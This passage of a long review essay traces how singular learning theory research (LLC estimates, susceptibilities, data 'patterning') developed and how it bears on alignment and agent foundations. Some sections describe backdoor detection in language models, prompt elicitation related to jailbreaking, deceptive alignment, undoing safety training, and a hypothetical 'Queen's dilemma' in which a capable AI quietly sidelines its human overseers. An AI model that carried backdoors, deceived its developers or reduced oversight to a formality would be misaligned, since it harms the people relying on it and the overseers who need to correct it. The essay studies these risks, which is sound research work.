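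A more serious mismatch appeared with large numbers of rules. For any finite number of rules, memorising them has a slightly lower loss, so a Bayesian learner would always switch to it eventually. The networks trained on 362 or more rules never switched. Perhaps they were too small, did not train for long enough, or lost their ability to change, or gradient descent may follow a different principle from the posterior. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

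The trade-off also doesn't explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and finds a simpler general solution much later. Explaining that would require the smaller terms of the formula, as it would for the regression model's falling LLC. SLT's account therefore explains well why a simple solution gives way to a complex one, but it isn't yet a general theory of how networks change during training.

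### What the results did to the plan

By February 2024, Timaeus had stopped calling the changes in larger models phase transitions, because they were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. It borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology instead, but still counted these stages as support for the same theory. The new hypothesis is weaker than the original and harder to refute, because it no longer requires abrupt changes or movement between critical points.

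The warning that transitions might be too infrequent has therefore partly come true. The sharp transitions the plan started from are well established in toy models but not in transformers. Even induction heads, the plan's example of a structure that forms abruptly, began to form gradually. Some of the heads started working together during the language model's second stage, before the researchers could measure any change in the model's predictions or in what the heads attended to. If stages count as transitions too, enough structure forms during them to be useful in small models, but Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to stand out in the LLC of a whole network.

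There is no sign so far that transitions are too frequent, since five stages are few enough to study one by one. But a more detailed analysis finds more transitions, because each attention head has its own curve with its own turning points. A large model has many more heads, and nobody has shown how to tell which of their changes are important.

The tests have gone furthest toward answering the concern that transitions would be too large. Wang and colleagues traced changes to particular attention heads, and even to a particular kind of data. The regression model is a partial exception, because the collapse of its weights began near the output and spread through several layers.

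Researchers know least about whether the structures are too isolated. The heads that cooperate on nested brackets show that structures can build on earlier ones, and that a head can change its role as this happens. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one group of heads in a model with 3 million parameters. None of these studies combined its findings into an account of how a whole network works, which was the plan's larger aim.

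The programme now also depends less on the answers. In 2025, Timaeus said that development remained central to its research but that SLT could support interpretability without it. Its newer tools, such as susceptibilities, can work on a fully trained model.

The hoped-for use in safety is still untested. To stop a dangerous capability from forming, a developer would have to recognise the change while it was happening and know what it meant. The changes in these experiments were harmless, and the researchers identified the stages afterwards, from checkpoints covering the whole run. Estimating the LLC throughout the two-layer language model's training was also slow, taking about 200 hours on one processor, though a version with fewer samples took about two hours. In August 2026, Hoogland reported that Timaeus had not built the detector for hidden behaviours that it had proposed two years earlier.

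## Reading larger models and steering their training

The 2023 plan was mainly to observe how networks develop. In 2025 several of the same researchers set out the larger aim of controlling that development through the training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argued that alignment requires a scientific account of how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

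### From data to behaviour

The loss is an average over the training data, so the data determine the loss landscape. The landscape influences which solution training finds, and that solution contains the algorithms the model will apply to new inputs. Developers act only at the start of this chain, by changing what the model learns from. They can fine-tune it on selected examples or train it on human preferences, but they don't choose the algorithms it learns.

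Testing only partly makes up for this. Two networks can do equally well on the training data and on similar tests but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently on other kinds of input.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argued that training could go wrong even if the data specified the right behaviour perfectly. Suppose the intended solution has the lowest loss, but a shortcut with slightly higher loss is simpler, meaning it has a lower LLC. By the free energy formula, the posterior favours the shortcut until there are enough examples, just as the learner in the earlier example favoured region A below about 4,170 examples. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model may often find a simpler rule that fits most of the examples.

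This argument assumes that gradient descent roughly follows the posterior, which the paper presents as a hypothesis. The paper's main evidence is the regression experiment, in which transformers first approached a general method and later memorised the training rules. There, the simpler solution was the one that worked on new problems. The experiment therefore supports the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but it doesn't show that simplicity usually works against alignment, which would have to be measured case by case.

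The paper calls interpretability "learning to read" and proposes a counterpart called patterning, or "learning to write". If researchers can measure how each piece of data affects a structure, they can in principle reverse the calculation and choose data that produce the structure they want. Under the 2023 plan, a developer who saw a dangerous structure forming might have stopped the training run. With patterning, the developer would instead change the data to prevent the structure from forming.

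Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues considered two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for most progress in machine learning. They replied that engineers also built the first steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures. The second is that nobody may be able to understand these systems well enough to make them safe. They conceded that this might be true, but thought recent progress in interpretability counted against the most pessimistic view. They also acknowledged that their account assumes fixed training data, so it covers only part of how developers now train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions help determine the data it learns from.

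### Susceptibilities

To find out how an attention head depends on a piece of text, a researcher could retrain the model with slightly more of that text and compare the results. A susceptibility estimates how the extra text would affect the head, without retraining. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a weak magnetic field.

The calculation starts from a hypothetical change in the data. A small share h of the training distribution q moves to the chosen text q′:

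q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

The researcher then samples parameter settings near the trained solution with SGLD, as in LLC estimation, and records two numbers for each sample. The first, φ, is the rise in the overall loss when only the head's weights take their sampled values and everything else stays fixed. The second is ℓ − L, the loss on the chosen text minus the average loss. The susceptibility is

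χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two numbers tend to rise and fall together.

The formula works because changing the data multiplies each sample's weight by exp(−nβh(ℓ − L)). Settings that predict the chosen text badly lose weight, so if φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. For small h, the average changes by nβ·h·χ.

Suppose the sampler visits four settings:

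| Setting | φ | ℓ − L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The averages are 0.025 and 0.3, and the covariance is 0.0015, so χ = −0.0015. With nβ = 30 and h = 0.01, the formula predicts that the average of φ will fall by 0.00045, to 0.02455. Reweighting the four samples directly gives the same answer to five decimal places. Since nβ times the average of φ is the head's estimated LLC, the susceptibility shows how the text affects the head's measured complexity.

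In a model with 16 heads, every token in a text has a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar lists. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used these lists to look for structure in Pythia-14M, an openly available language model with 14 million parameters. They found 510 interpretable clusters of tokens, including grammatical patterns, pieces of code and mathematical notation.

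Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability method that trains a second network to separate a model's internal activity into distinct features. This agreement is useful because the two methods are quite different. The other half may reflect structure the autoencoders missed, or may be groupings that matter little to how the model works.

### Patterning

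In January 2026 Wang and Murfet turned this measurement into a method for choosing data. They collected the susceptibilities into a matrix χ, with a row for each property they wanted to control and a column for each training example. If dh is a small change in the weights of the examples, the properties change by

dμ = χ·dh

up to a constant factor. To produce a desired change dμ, they solved for

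dh = χ†·dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that gives the smallest change in the data that will work.

For example, suppose the aim is to raise one property by 1, and two training examples have susceptibilities of 3 and 1. Raising their weights by 0.3 and 0.1 achieves this, because 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. Raising only the first weight by 0.333 would also work, but the sum of squared changes would be larger, at 0.111 instead of 0.1. Some targets may be impossible to reach, because no reweighting of the available data moves the properties in the desired direction.

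Wang and Murfet first tried to control the formation of induction heads in the 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier studies of developmental stages. One direction of variation in the susceptibilities separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens. They multiplied the loss on the tokens furthest in that direction by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks with each multiplier.

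With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Networks trained with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Suppressing the repeated sequences had side effects on how the networks responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and every change in the weights raised the loss on the original data.

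One would expect removing the examples that reward a circuit to prevent it from forming. The more informative result is that susceptibilities identified those examples without anyone labelling each token.

The second experiment, a harder test, trained networks to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are wrongly nested. A network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Its answers on the omitted strings showed which method it had learned, because only a network that counted brackets would accept them.

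Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 existing networks, then compared the three networks that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution, so adding more of them should favour counting. They expected strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets to have the opposite effect.

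They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

On the "almost nested" data, all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" data shifted networks towards checking the nesting, as intended, but for a different reason than the researchers had predicted. They had expected the LLC of the counting solution to rise, but the LLC of both solutions fell, and the nesting solution's fell further. They suggested that the change in the data was too large for a formula that is exact only for very small changes.

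This experiment is the best evidence so far that LLCs can guide training as well as describe it. A few kinds of example changed which method the networks learned, even though both methods give the same answer on those examples. But the researchers already had networks that used each method and could measure the difference between them. A developer worried about a new kind of deception would not usually have a network with the unwanted solution to compare with a good one.

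The method also used a lot of compute. Training the small language model took about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs one sample through the network. The induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. Wang and Murfet expected this ratio to fall for larger models, and suggested training a second model to predict susceptibilities.

### A reward model with nine billion parameters

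The first practical use of patterning came in September 2026. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers train the chatbot to earn high scores. Many reward models prefer long or heavily formatted answers even when they are wrong. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model from Google.

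They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test that pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. In Easy pairs, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and in Hard pairs the reverse is true. In Normal pairs, the styles match. A model that relies on style does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

Wang and colleagues trained the reward model once and estimated how each training example affected its loss on the three kinds of pair. They then reweighted the examples to try to make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and trained it again. A second version used 15 targets, one for each combination of difficulty and subject area. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test.

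| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17. The gain on Hard pairs was about as large as the best gain reported for SteerRM, a rival method, on a different reward model. But the loss on Easy pairs was almost as large as the gain on Hard ones, and accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly, so the reward model relied less on style but did not become more accurate overall. With 15 targets, the RM-Bench average improved, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by more than four points.

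The weights also helped explain why the version with three targets became much worse at judging answers to safety-related questions that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the decline to a small class of training examples, confirmed this by removing those examples, and used the finding to design the 15 targets.

Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked on a model from Meta's Llama family. If this holds more generally, developers could do the compute-intensive calculation on a small model and use the weights on a large one. The transfer also suggests that the weights depend more on the data than on the internals of a particular model.

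The experiment used patterning in a weaker sense than the original proposal. In January, Wang and Murfet distinguished their method from other ways of selecting data by its focus on internal structure, whereas the reward-model study used losses on a test as its targets. The researchers argue that averaging these losses over nearby parameter settings captures something about how the model reaches its answers, but their goal was to change its test results. The experiment is evidence that the calculation works on a large model, but much weaker evidence that anyone can specify and install a particular mechanism in one.

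### Checking the LLC in large language models

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large language model, so researchers need indirect checks on their estimates. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared the LLC with how far they could compress Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed the models mainly by quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a limited number of values.

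SLT predicts a connection because a solution with a low LLC leaves its parameters more room to move, so rounding them should do less damage. Urdshals and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the number of bits needed per parameter if the loss is to rise by no more than ε:

bits ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters. In a regular model λ/d is 1/2, so a tolerance of 1/1,024 requires about 5 bits. If λ/d were 0.1, it would require only about 1.

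For checkpoints from across training, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with higher estimated LLCs needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). Other compression methods gave broadly similar results.

This is encouraging because the compression test doesn't use the sampler that LLC estimates depend on. But the fits left out some checkpoints, and the LLC and the required precision both rose during training, so they could be closely correlated without one explaining the other.

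Less evidence exists on finding structure inside models of this size. The 510 clusters came from a model with 14 million parameters. Wang and Murfet mentioned preliminary measurements of susceptibilities in models with billions of parameters, but gave no results.

### Comparison with a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether SLT's measurements agree with a mechanism identified in another way. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, predicts closing brackets. They used all 154 published checkpoints and measured 144 components (the attention heads and the processing layers between them).

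They first identified the circuit without using SLT, by disabling components and observing how the predictions changed. Its 26 components worked in five stages to read the brackets, keep track of the open ones and choose the right one to close. Removing the internal signals that tracked open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random signals left it at about 60%.

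The usual sampler, SGLD, moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Restricting the movement enough to prevent this produced samples that carried no information about the data. Ji and colleagues therefore used small random displacements and kept only those that barely affected the predictions.

The next table compares these measurements with a component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions change when the component is disabled. "Curvature" is how steeply the predictions change, in total, as the component's weights move. "Constrained directions" is the number of independent ways the weights can't move freely, and is the quantity closest to the LLC. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly.

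| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| LLC and causal effect at the end of training | 0.64 |
| The same comparison on natural text containing brackets | 0.16 |
| Changes in curvature and in the same component's effect | 0.51 |
| Changes in curvature and in the typical component's effect | 0.50 |
| Changes in constrained directions and in effect, outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| Changes in constrained directions and in effect, inside the circuit | 0.09 |

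At the end of training, the LLC ranked components fairly well on the artificial bracket strings. This agreement mostly disappeared on natural text, though the researchers had not identified the circuit on such text. The curvature figures show that much of the agreement during training came from a trend across the whole model. A component's curvature followed the typical component's effect almost as well as it followed its own effect.

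The result inside the circuit is the most discouraging for monitoring. Once a component has taken on its role, it can become more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which leaves the count of constrained directions unchanged. An evaluator who watched only that count could miss an important mechanism growing stronger.

Shared functions were also hard to detect. The eight attention heads in the first layer could partly replace one another, so disabling all of them together did far more damage than the total from disabling each one alone. Measurements of single heads correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with their combined effect (0.03).

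In the region where predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. The correction for more complicated geometry was typically about 0.03% of the total at the setting where the researchers tested it. This suggests that older, simpler tools could produce much the same local measurements as SLT, though it doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorems.

Ji and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They argued that SLT's measurements and causal experiments describe the same computation, provided that the samples stay close to the trained model. They also measured how the predictions respond when a specific component's output is slightly strengthened, and found that a measurement based on this response tracked the component's causal effect very closely. Their study covered one model and one artificial task, so it can't show how well these tools work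 in general.

### What became of the 2024 proposals

Hoogland's final report of August 2026 shows what became of the four practical projects that Timaeus had proposed in 2024.

The safety test based on internal structure became "singular psychometrics", the project with UK AISI on memorised test answers. Timaeus expected to finish it in March 2025 but never published it. Hoogland explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, which made the project less valuable. Some of the rest went into the compression study.

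Timaeus did not build its detector for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hoogland wrote that someone else had succeeded using the Bayesian influence function, a close relative of the susceptibility that he had helped to develop. He didn't name the project, but his description fits *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), by three researchers at the University of Melbourne.

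Their method needs a small set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. It samples nearby parameter settings and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted inputs. It usually does for a normal input, but the link is weaker for an input that triggers a backdoor, because a well-hidden backdoor depends on weights that can change without affecting ordinary behaviour.

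Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on image models with seven kinds of attack and four datasets. It averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, it ranked a backdoored input as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time. It also worked on models trained to disguise their internal activity, where detectors that read that activity directly failed. This is the clearest practical success for the family of methods. But the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and nobody has shown that deception arising in ordinary training would leave the same trace.

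The project on many-shot jailbreaking did not happen. Hoogland pointed instead to related work on finding prompts that produce a given behaviour, which Baker, Pathak and colleagues published in July 2026 as *Elicitation without Backpropagation*. They studied small transformers trained on artificial sequences, each generated by a hidden rule. These models can predict well by inferring the likely rule from the sequence so far.

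For example, suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of coins that land heads either 70% or 30% of the time. A prompt of six heads makes the first kind of coin about 161 times as likely as the second, so the model will predict mostly heads. The new method first samples text from the transformer without a prompt to find which rules its predictions can follow. It then searches for a prompt that favors the rules most likely to produce the desired output. The search doesn't need to run the transformer again, so the same samples can be reused for many goals.

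Baker and colleagues compared their method with a standard one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, by measuring how well the prompts each produced achieved three kinds of goal, such as making the model produce correctly nested brackets. The new method did much better with six-token prompts on the more complex of two kinds of sequence. The standard method was as good or better on the simpler kind, and on nested brackets with 50-token prompts. These results concern how a trained model interprets its prompt. They don't test SLT's account of training or show that the method can find dangerous prompts for a commercial chatbot.

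| Proposed in 2024 | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety test based on internal structure | Unpublished; some ideas reused by Urdshals and colleagues |
| Backdoor detector | Not built by Timaeus; an outside group succeeded with a related method |
| Study of simplicity and deceptive alignment | Conceptual work published by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues; applied work continues in patterning |
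| Study of many-shot jailbreaking | Not done; Baker and colleagues studied related questions |

The final report doesn't mention the further project with Gradient Institute on undoing safety training. Timaeus produced a good deal of research in these two years, but none of the four projects led to a standalone safety tool that developers could use.

### Use and judgement outside the group

In early 2025, Timaeus hoped to improve the safety of leading models soon. The experiments published since then used openly available models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Neither these studies nor Hoogland's final report names any frontier developer as a user of LLCs, susceptibilities or patterning, but companies don't publish all their internal methods, so some may have tried them.

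Academic reviewers have been fairly receptive. ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the papers on patterning, token clusters and backdoor detection. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the compression study. Reviewers found the work sound and interesting enough to publish, which is a lower standard than showing that it makes AI safer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) list developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of mechanistic interpretability, and include the LLC in its mathematical appendix. They are cautious about the field as a whole, and say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

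## Which agent foundations questions the new programme takes up

A research programme continues an older one if it addresses the same questions, or if nobody could answer those questions without its results. Sharing researchers or a taste for mathematics is not enough, and neither is being generally useful. Almost any finding about neural networks might help with alignment, so a result counts here only if a particular step in answering the older question depends on it.

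The table applies this test to the four parts of agent foundations and to two problems from MIRI's 2014 agenda: corrigibility, meaning that a machine lets people correct it, and value specification, meaning a formal statement of the goals it should have. The rows overlap. For example, as *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* points out, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts, so an unwanted goal in one part also threatens the agent's future versions.

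| Question | What SLT work has produced | What it has only proposed | Same question? | Would an answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted goals inside a trained system | A formula for which of two solutions a Bayesian learner favours; data that shift networks from one method to another | Predicting when training produces deception | Partly | Yes, on SLT or another theory of what training selects |
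| World models and concepts | Groups of tokens that a model treats alike; a theory of learning with imperfect models | An account of how structure in data becomes structure in a network | Partly | Possibly |
| Trust in a more capable successor | A reward model with less bias towards style | Measures of which learned behaviour survives new conditions | Slightly | Only if the successor is a trained network |
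| Decision theory | Nothing | Nothing | No | No |
| Corrigibility | Nothing direct | Measuring how easily further training undoes safety training | No | Nobody has shown this |
| Specification of values | Nothing direct | Two routes from learning theory to human values | No | Only if one of the routes works |

### Unwanted goals inside a trained system

SLT comes closest to agent foundations on subsystem alignment, the problem that a search for a system with one goal can find a system with another, as when a search for a pizza-maker finds a dough-kneader. The free energy formula predicts which of two equally accurate solutions a Bayesian learner will favour, and Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment produced a small example of the problem, in which two methods fitted the training data equally well. UK AISI wants researchers to map such outcomes much more widely, including the conditions under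 which some training runs develop deceptive tendencies.

However, a method for checking brackets is not a goal. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimizer or an agent. Researchers can't tell this from the LLC, because it measures how tightly the loss constrains a solution, and a memorised list could have the same LLC as a planner. To predict when training will produce a hidden goal, researchers would need a theory of what training selects, and SLT is a candidate. They would also need a definition of a goal that they could apply to a network's weights, which SLT work has not supplied.

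Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues came closer to the subject of goals when they discussed instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different aims would pursue many of the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources. They read it both as a claim about rational agents and as a hypothesis about data, that large networks may keep discovering these strategies because they are useful in so many situations. The second reading makes the philosophical argument testable, because researchers could look for such patterns in networks and measure how firmly training establishes them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reported no such experiment.

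### World models and concepts

An agent smaller than its world cannot include the true world among its hypotheses. SLT covers part of this problem, because the free energy formula compares regions by the best setting in each, and under certain technical conditions that setting need not match the source of the data exactly. This suits neural networks, since, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues remark, nobody believes that an image classifier learns the exact distribution behind its training images.

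But the formula assumes that the source of the data stays fixed, so SLT's main theorems don't apply to Demski and Garrabrant's hardest cases, in which a belief alters the world it describes. Reinforcement learning raises a milder version of this problem, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest building on existing Bayesian statistics for non-independent data. SLT work hasn't addressed uncertainty about mathematics, the subject of logical induction.

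The two fields share a hypothesis about concepts, that structure inside a model reflects structure in the world. Murfet told Filan that many networks seem to learn similar representations, and that the data are what their training runs have in common. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues go further and treat algorithms as hidden features of the world, a view they relate to Wentworth's. The 510 token clusters in Pythia-14M are a concrete product of this line of work.

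A list of clusters doesn't explain why a grouping counts as one concept and not two, or when a person and a network share a concept. Natural latents give conditions for translating concepts between them, and someone could use SLT's measurements to check whether trained networks meet those conditions. The agent foundations researchers at Resolution evidently regard the question as open, since Gillen lists understanding concepts as one of the team's current projects. That project starts from earlier work called Condensation, not from SLT.

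### Trust, correction and choice

MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) describes the problem of trusting a more capable successor, and one of its examples is a person building an AI system. All alignment research would continue agent foundations if the problem were described that broadly, so the test should use the narrower question of what grounds the designer could have for trusting the system.

SLT might provide one kind of reason to trust a successor. A developer who could measure which behaviours a network had learned firmly would have evidence from inside the network as well as its test results. This would help only with successors that are trained networks, and it doesn't address the obstacle from Löb's theorem, which concerns an agent's trust in its own future reasoning. Gillen's team has a separate project on trust and legitimacy.

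Demski and Garrabrant also placed Goodhart's law under robust delegation. The law holds that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises for it. A reward model that scores longer answers higher is a plain example. The patterning experiment of September 2026 made one such model less biased but somewhat less accurate elsewhere. This repaired one faulty measure, but agent foundations researchers wanted a theory of how measures fail.

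There is less to report on corrigibility. The project that Timaeus planned with Gradient Institute, on undoing safety training, concerned whether good behaviour lasts. A corrigible system must let its developers change it, which can conflict with making its behaviour last. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a relevant failure, the "Queen's dilemma", but propose no criterion for a system that would avoid it. In this dilemma, a very capable system learns that people make comparatively poor decisions. It might then sideline them without ever openly contradicting them, leaving human oversight in form only.

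SLT researchers have not taken up decision theory. The learner in SLT makes predictions and never chooses between actions, so the problem of the $5 and $10 bills doesn't arise. Extending SLT to reinforcement learning would introduce choices, but the usual theory of reinforcement learning still puts the agent outside its environment, as AIXI does. Gillen's team is looking for better foundations for game theory, a related subject that SLT researchers haven't taken up either.

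### Programs as singularities

The best mathematical case for continuity comes from Murfet's work on programs. Agent foundations often models a learner as choosing among computer programs, as AIXI does. Altair counts the associated theory, algorithmic information theory, among his core tools. In that theory, the simplest explanation of some data is the shortest program that produces them. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) keeps the programs but replaces length with SLT's measure of simplicity.

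Murfet and Troiani worked with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a machine follows a table of rules that specifies, for each state and symbol read, which symbol to write, which state to enter and how to move along the tape. A universal machine can run any other machine by looking up that machine's rules on a separate tape. Murfet and Troiani let these look-ups return wrong entries by replacing each entry in the rules with a probability distribution over possible entries. This fills the gaps between exact programs with a continuous space of noisy ones. The loss measures how badly a noisy program predicts the right answers, and every exact program that gives the right answers is a minimum.

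The shape of the loss around that minimum depends on which errors matter. Let g_i(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of entry i makes the answer wrong for input x. Then

½ · ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = E_x[g_i(x) · g_j(x)]

where H is a polynomial with the same relevant geometry as the loss, w_i and w_j measure the errors in entries i and j, and E_x is the average over inputs. If every entry affects the answers in its own independent way, the loss curves upwards in all directions, as in a regular model. If some entries make no difference, or only duplicate the effect of others, the program is a singularity.

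Their fullest example is a machine that accepts strings containing an A. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, using only A and B. Its code can vary in 30 directions, and the loss curves upwards in just four of them. In 24 directions, a single error never changes an answer. The remaining two arise because different errors have proportional effects:

| Error | Strings it affects | Number of ways it spoils the answer |
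|---|---|---|
| Fails to accept on reading an A | BA | 1 |
| Stays put instead of moving right | BA | 2 |
| Moves left instead of right | BA | 1 |
| Switches back to rejecting after accepting | A, AB, AA | 1 for each string |

If the six strings are equally likely, the average product for the first two errors is (1 × 2)/6, or about 0.33. In theory, a small rise in the second error cancels a fall twice as large in the first. This exchange is impossible in practice because an exact program has no errors to reduce, but it shows that the two rules have related functions. The fourth error affects different strings and has a separate direction.

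Two programs that always give the same answers can therefore have different geometry, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one to the other. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. The learner need not prefer the shorter program. Murfet explained to Filan that short instructions are no good if they are too fragile to carry out reliably. Suppose an answer depends on three entries, each with a 1% chance of being misread. If any one error spoils the answer, the program fails about 3% of the time. If it takes at least two errors to spoil it, the program fails about 0.03% of the time. Murfet and Troiani found that error correction flattens the loss around a program, and used this to derive upper bounds on the learning coefficient.

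This bears directly on an older argument about unwanted goals. Paul Christiano, Hubinger and others had argued from a preference for short programs that training might favour certain kinds of solution, some of them dangerous. Murfet told Filan that description length was the wrong measure of what the posterior favours, although the worry might still be justified. This example meets the test because an SLT result corrects a step in an alignment argument.

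The work is still several steps from answering a question about trained networks. The largest step is from Turing machines to neural networks, a link that Murfet and Troiani offer only as a hypothesis. Murfet speculated that "backup heads", attention heads that take over when another fails, reflect the same preference for robust solutions. The eight heads in Pythia-1B that could partly replace one another fit that idea, but this redundancy could have other causes. The geometry also depends on which universal machine the theorist chooses and how they encode it.

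Another gap is behaviour that testing never triggers, like the late 0 in Demski and Garrabrant's toy problem. Murfet and Troiani's programs run for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs. Rules that only a later step would use have no effect on the loss, so they would appear as flat directions, and the geometry would not distinguish them from rules that do nothing at all.

The machines in these examples also have no goals. They classify strings, and none of them reasons about its own code, so the work doesn't address decision theory either. But Murfet speculated that agents trained by reinforcement learning might favour strategies that survive disturbances to their weights. If so, corrigibility could be harder to achieve, because developers correct a network by changing its weights.

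### Sharp left turns

In its 2024 request to donors, Timaeus said its near-term projects would prepare it to study "sharp left turns", which it considered a central problem in alignment. A sharp left turn is a point at which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour does not. Murfet had learned the term from a 2022 post by Soares, who had co-written MIRI's agenda eight years earlier.

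Murfet restated the problem for Filan in terms of data. Some patterns in the data are deep, meaning they explain very many examples. Soares's example was arithmetic, and planning and reasoning may be similar. The behaviour that developers later add through human feedback may be shallower. If circumstances then change a great deal, the network might keep the deep structures and lose the shallow ones.

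Some evidence supports parts of this. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that other researchers have easily undone safety training with further training, which suggests that safety training makes only shallow changes. Neither finding shows that planning is deep and good behaviour shallow in the sense Murfet needs.

To test the idea, researchers would have to identify the patterns in the data, trace each one to a structure in the model, measure how deep that structure is and predict which structures will survive a given change. Murfet said in 2024 that his story had little support and that only the link between data and stages of development was fairly well understood. Susceptibilities have since made it easier to trace patterns to structures, but they are exact only for very small changes in the data, and a sharp left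 turn involves a very large one. Murfet hoped the mathematics of how singularities deform would provide a measure of stability, but neither the LLC nor the susceptibility is such a measure.

Even so, SLT researchers have taken up a question from agent foundations. Soares asked why alignment might fail to generalise when abilities do, and SLT researchers have described what a measurable answer would look like.

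### From learning theory to human values

The founders of Resolution acknowledged that SLT might give developers "the knobs", the points in training at which intervention has most influence, but not the settings, or what the model's behaviour should be. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues similarly defined alignment as getting a system to try to do what a human wants, and set aside the question of whose purposes it should serve. Kosoy and Garrett Baker, an SLT enthusiast, have each suggested a way to extend the work to the questions it leaves out.

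In her review of the 2023 plan by Hoogland and colleagues, Kosoy suggests that a theory of generalisation might let researchers infer people's values from their behaviour. People's behaviour comes from their values through a learning process in the brain, so the theory would have to be universal enough to cover that process as well as neural networks. At the least, such a theory might help researchers define "human values" precisely enough to prove theorems about alignment.

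Someone would first have to address the two gaps Kosoy found in SLT, and then show that brains generalise in the way the theory describes, which she assumed for the sake of the suggestion. The backward step is a separate problem, because a person who keeps skipping the gym may not care about health, or may care and lack willpower, and the behaviour looks the same. A theory of learning would narrow the possibilities only if it also described which mistakes people tend to make. Kosoy offered the idea in a single sentence, and it should be treated only as a reason to study generalisation.

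Baker described a much longer route in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a dialogue by kave. He started from Kosoy's method of proving limits on an agent's regret. Regret is the gap between what an agent achieves and what it could have achieved had it known its environment from the start. If it earns 90 points when it could have earned 100, its regret is 10. When the points reflect what people want, a proof that regret stays low is to some extent a proof of alignment.

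Baker's objection was that such proofs decide in advance what form human values take, usually a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. He wanted to derive the form from a theory that had stayed in contact with experiments. His plan was to:

- extend SLT from prediction to reinforcement learning
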